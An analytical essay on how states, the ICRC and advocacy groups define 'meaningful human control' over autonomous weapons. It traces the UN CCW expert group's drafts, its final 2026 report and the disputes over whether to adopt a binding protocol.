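In its 2013 report, Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and set three requirements for it. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a particular target and the likely effects. A person must take some positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and launch the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

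A rule that a person must start each attack with a positive action can be strict or loose, depending on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander releases a munition that carries six small warheads and destroys six trucks over an hour. If the attack is the release, she started it with one positive action. If each strike is an attack, she started none of them, because the munition found every truck by itself. The advocacy group Article 36 has warned against stretching the word "attack". The law requires people to judge each attack, so the more strikes a single attack includes, the less they have to judge about each strike.

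Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out a longer list of requirements in a 2016 briefing paper for the United Nations talks. They say the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. They also call for timely human judgement and action, the potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard.

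Horowitz and Scharre ask for informed decisions, testing and training, but not for the ability to intervene. A commander could meet all their conditions with a weapon that nobody can recall, as users of many homing missiles presumably do.

US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons uses the term "judgment" rather than "control". It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. Operators don't have to control the weapon by hand, but people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators, and interfaces that they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching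 functions on and off. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive became the de facto national policy because no statute governed these weapons. This paragraph describes the January 2023 text, before the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

| Rule | Direct operation | Power to stop the weapon | Knowledge | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
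| Article 36 (2013) | A person must start each attack | Not listed | Target area, reasons for the target, likely effects | Planners need this information too |
| Roff and Moyes (2016) | Not required | Potential for timely intervention | Intended outcome, technology, context | Counts towards control |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Not required | Not required | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | Counts, with testing and training |
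| US directive (2023) | Not required | Procedures for switching off functions, but no veto over every attack | How the weapon works | Counts, with limits on time and area |

None of these rules requires a person to steer the weapon, but all of them would forbid a commander to launch a munition without knowing what it might hit. They differ most on whether a person must be able to stop it. The directive comes closest to treating planning alone as enough control, provided that the planners understand the weapon. It sets no minimum for "appropriate" levels of judgement, so nobody can check whether a level was appropriate without a further standard. Its practical force comes mostly from its specific requirements for testing, training and limits on time and area, which an inspector can check.

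Accountability is an odd item in a list of components of control, because an army can hold an officer accountable for a strike she couldn't have prevented. Article 36 and Roff and Moyes seem to have included it because responsibility is one of the things they want human control to ensure.

### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini ask what human control is for and identify three roles for people. A person should act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction doesn't turn into an attack on civilians. Human control should also make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent rather than an artificial one makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

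To secure these roles, states would have to guarantee the quality of human involvement through training and design, and decide which powers over the weapon belong exclusively to its human operators. Amoroso and Tamburrini call these powers *control privileges* and consider settling them the more important problem. They borrow a phrase from Estonia and Finland, which had referred to the final interaction between a human and a weapon before the weapon delivers force.

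*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* proposes that the required level of human control should vary with the weapon and its use. The strictest levels would apply by default, because people are uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave. States could relax this default for particular weapons and uses, but only through an international agreement that lists the exceptions, and only if less control would still preserve all three human roles.

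Because the forum works by consensus, one government can now block new limits on autonomous weapons by withholding its agreement. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, strict control would be the default, and one government could block any exception to it. But states would first have to agree to the rule, and those that want more freedom have little reason to.

A ship's defence against missiles is a good candidate for an exception. It needs to act faster than people can, and a missile has no crew, so shooting one down isn't a decision about anyone's life. A munition that searches for and attacks warships in an otherwise empty sea is a harder case. The risk to civilians is small and the commander is easy to identify, but sailors will die. A moral agent has decided on their deaths only if the decision to launch counts as a decision to kill them. Varying control with the circumstances therefore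 confines the dispute about delegation to particular cases but doesn't remove it.

### A ban by another name

Under some interpretations of "meaningful human control", no autonomous weapon can be under human control. If control requires human input into the selection of every target, a rule that all weapons must be under human control bans every autonomous weapon. A government that thought it was agreeing only to regulate these weapons could later find that it had agreed to ban them.

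The objection is to banning the weapons through the meaning of a word, not to bans in general. Asaro and O'Connell argue openly for prohibitions and give reasons that people can examine. The objection applies only to readings that require someone to choose or approve each target. Roff and Moyes's conditions don't rule the weapons out, because a munition can select its own targets and still have a supervisor who can call it off in time.

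A very loose reading, by contrast, would make the rule forbid almost nothing. If programming a weapon is enough to control it, every weapon that works as programmed is under human control. A useful rule should allow some uses and forbid others. For example, it might allow the ten-minute munition over the open sea and forbid the one that spends a day over a town attacking vehicles of roughly the right shape.

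### The chair's question

The United Nations talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In May 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law of war always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks its target, or whether people could instead exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand.

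Most respondents accepted indirect control, according to *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025). Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control isn't always necessary, and Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France added that some situations would need more direct control during use, such as the power to deactivate the weapon where feasible. Russia listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with testing and timely intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that people need to control the weapon's effects but don't need direct physical control of it at all times.

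Austria agreed that control could be indirect but denied that this meant exercising it earlier. It said people need control both while developing a weapon and while using it, and that indirect control is a different quality of control. Human Rights Watch, the most sceptical, wanted people to exercise control at the time of the attack, because someone has to judge then whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. It added that a kill switch gives meaningful control only if the operator has time to use it.

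By 2025, few governments defended the strict view that control must be direct, and their disagreement had shifted to terminology. Several delegations distinguished control from judgement but defined the two terms differently. South Africa used "control" for directly operating and engaging with the weapon, and "judgement" for deciding when, how and under what conditions to use it. Australia counted design, testing and limits on a mission as control, and reserved "judgement" for decisions by commanders and others in the chain of command.

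Australia and South Africa could both vote for "human judgement and control" and mean different things by it. If a commander limits a munition to ten minutes over one patch of sea, Australia would call the limit a control measure, while South Africa's definitions seem to make it part of her judgement, since she is setting the conditions of use. The United States objected to joining the two terms "in a single package", arguing that states already interpreted them differently. It preferred to spell out the existing legal rules and the measures that help people follow them. Article 36 replied that the phrase was only an "overarching shorthand", which the more specific obligations in the draft would fill out.

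### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains those specific measures. States had agreed to it only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. Its general rule is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. States should ensure this through measures that include the following:

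- A responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Mission parameters that the weapon can't significantly change without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
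- Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

This list doesn't require a person to steer the weapon or approve each target. Because of the words "and/or", it doesn't require a veto either. A munition with no radio link could satisfy the fourth measure with a fuse that disarms it after ten minutes. A separate paragraph forbids using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

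The draft rightly distinguishes between the two munitions. The commander at sea can anticipate what her munition will hit, and she has limited its time, area and targets. The commander who sends one over a town for a day has limited very little, and a profile that fits "any vehicle of roughly the right shape" doesn't confine the weapon to military objects. The draft isn't a disguised ban on autonomous weapons, because it treats the two munitions differently even though both select their own targets.

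It is less clear how much the draft requires. "Adequately" and "significantly" are open to interpretation, and the measures are only ones that states "should" take. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers asked the chair to say that people must always keep judgement and control over the selection and attack of targets. They also worried about letting a weapon modify its mission in ways that someone considers insignificant.

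"Context-appropriate" also leaves open who decides what the context requires. In the 2025 consultation, Ireland said that a weapon at sea might need less direct control than one in a city, and that the nature of the target and the weapon's reliability also matter. Human Rights Watch objected that the level of human control should instead determine where people may use a weapon, and warned that weapons built for empty places tend to spread or be misused elsewhere. The two approaches may give the same answer for a particular mission, since under either one a munition with little human control belongs at sea. They differ when an army already wants to use such a munition over a town. Under Human Rights Watch's approach, the army can't argue that the circumstances there make more control impracticable.

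### The last week of negotiation

The group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The UN's transcripts of that week come from speech-recognition software and aren't official records, but they show fairly clearly what delegations argued about.

Part of the argument was about the chair's change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could easily be read as requiring continuous control over the weapon's operation. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs.

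This disagreement is about what control is. A fuse that disarms a munition after ten minutes is a control in the engineer's sense, like a thermostat. Whether it also gives a person control depends on who set it and whether that person could have set it differently. The British wording can include both senses, but it could also let a state count a technical safeguard as control when nobody responsible for the attack chose it. A representative of Nottingham University therefore asked the group to put "human" back before "control", according to a United Nations transcript of the debate on 3 September.

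Ireland proposed that people should retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The point about air defence is a good one, as the ship's operator with 1.25 seconds for each missile illustrates. But a capacity to intervene doesn't contradict autonomy. Frankfurt's driver retains the capacity to brake even when not touching the pedal, and a munition with a working link can select its own targets while a supervisor retains the capacity to recall it. If Ireland's wording required such a capacity at every moment, it would have excluded weapons that nobody can stop, but not every autonomous weapon.

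The ICRC restated its view that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It did not regard this as a new rule, because under existing law users are already expected to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. It then argued that states must not treat the listed measures as optional, because they set no maximum area or duration and so were already a minimum. It also wanted to restore the text's mention of the number of attacks, and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

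Canada accepted indirect control too, but denied that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations. Canada and the ICRC roughly agree about what control is but disagree about how much of it to require. The ICRC read the measures as all being required in every case, while Canada read them as options to choose from according to the circumstances.

The draft circulated on 3 September sharpened this argument by adding "as feasible" to a paragraph about the factors people should consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka objected that the phrase could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. A commander might say that closer supervision wasn't feasible in a fast battle, when the army had made it infeasible by choosing a weapon that attacks so quickly. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the whole list as factors they could choose from. On the last day, Human Rights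 Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the text as it stood or a stronger version, and above all to keep the paragraph that recognised the need for human control and judgement.

### What the final report kept and dropped

The group adopted its final report by consensus. The chair gives the date as Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The two accounts are compatible, because the chair had proposed that the delegates "stop the clock" and continue into the night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, reports that the agreement included 128 countries.

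In den Bosch summarised the report at a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. It also contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

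Human Rights Watch agrees that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement, but calls it "significantly watered down" and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. It says the final version narrows the relevant law to the law of war and no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

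The December draft left out all four terms, and observers complained in January that previously agreed language on three of them was missing. The terms later returned, but the draft of 3 September dropped explainability and the final report dropped the other three. Delegations had trouble saying how much of each quality a weapon needs. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia wanted to add a word such as "adequately" and said that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Ukraine thought it common sense that any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon. Stop Killer Robots went further and linked all four qualities to control itself, saying that people need them to understand what a weapon will do.

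For predictability, the loss may be smaller than it looks. If people must still understand a weapon's anticipated effects, a commander can't lawfully launch one without some idea of what it might hit. The same requirement partly protects reliability, since she can hardly anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing how often it fails.

The loss of the other two terms is harder to make up for. The United Kingdom explained that "traceable" here usually means being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's output, not being able to find the person who is accountable. If a munition destroys a parcel van and there is no record of what its sensors registered and how its software classified the van, investigators may never learn that the munition attacks every van of that model. The next commander will then have no reason to keep it away from them. A commander can satisfy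 a duty to anticipate effects by using the best information available at launch, but that information will improve only if somebody can find out why earlier strikes went wrong.

Dropping design and development is hard to reconcile with accepting indirect control. If people may control a weapon through decisions they make beforehand, engineers make many of those decisions. France, for instance, had said that people should exercise control while developing and programming the system. The chair's summary suggests that some earlier stages are still covered, so the omission may matter less in practice.

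Before the adoption, the chair put on record the group's understanding that choosing a category of targets for a weapon doesn't by itself take the weapon outside the text's definition if the weapon selects which members of the category to attack. The group also understood an exception for a "specific group of targets" to cover only a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The American directive makes almost the same distinction between a specific group and a general class.

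Türkiye then made its own statement, which appears in a United Nations transcript of that evening's meeting. It said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, and that the text doesn't oblige people to keep a weapon under "constant direct human control" from start to finish. It added that the text allows autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand.

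One country's statement doesn't settle what the others agreed to, but on direct control Türkiye said little that the ICRC hadn't said earlier in the week. They also agree that the text adds no new standard, but they mean very different things by this. The ICRC thinks existing law already obliges every user to control a weapon's effects. Türkiye, which isn't a party to the 1977 protocol that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, said the obligations in the text apply to each state only as far as that state already has them. It also declined to accept that these obligations reflect settled customary law.

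### Whether to be bound

States can agree on what control is, and even on how much to require, without agreeing to be bound by a treaty. The report was a "set of elements of an instrument", and the group's mandate required it not to prejudge what kind of instrument that would be. This probably made consensus easier, since accepting the wording on control did not oblige a government to follow it.

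| | What counts as control | How much to require | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Limits, testing and intervention as well as direct control | Each state decides | Against |
| Türkiye | Not necessarily constant or direct | Nothing beyond a state's existing obligations | Against |
| Austria | Direct or indirect, in development and in use | Preferred the stronger word "meaningful" | For |
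| ICRC | Control over the weapon's effects | All the listed measures, and bans on some weapons | For |
| Human Rights Watch | Control at the time of the attack | Meaningful control, and a ban on weapons that target people | For |

Russia and the ICRC hold similar positions in the first column but very different ones in the other two. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for complying with the law, that states should choose its forms and methods, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. A better definition of control would do little to change Russia's position, but it might do more to narrow the gap between Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, which both want binding rules but disagree about how far in advance a person may decide.

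A state can oppose a treaty and still support detailed rules. In 2025 the United States and ten other countries, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom, submitted draft articles on prohibitions and other regulatory measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The articles are based on the existing law of war.

By the time the group finished, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its parties according to Human Rights Watch. Austria found the report well below its expectations but wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a protocol. It warned that another round of discussion would solve nothing.

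The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Anews reported that the conference gave the group of experts two more years, this time to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The mandate allows a binding protocol but doesn't require one. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS reported that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one.

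Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one immediately. It asked them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It also pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the existing law of war still applies to these weapons. However, states lack a protocol with prohibitions and restrictions written specifically for autonomous weapons.

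A legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons could be less strict than a voluntary code. If the protocol required human control but let each government decide what form that control takes, almost any army could claim to comply. A voluntary code could set a maximum duration, a defined perimeter and a list of permitted targets, and outsiders could then see which armies were keeping to it.
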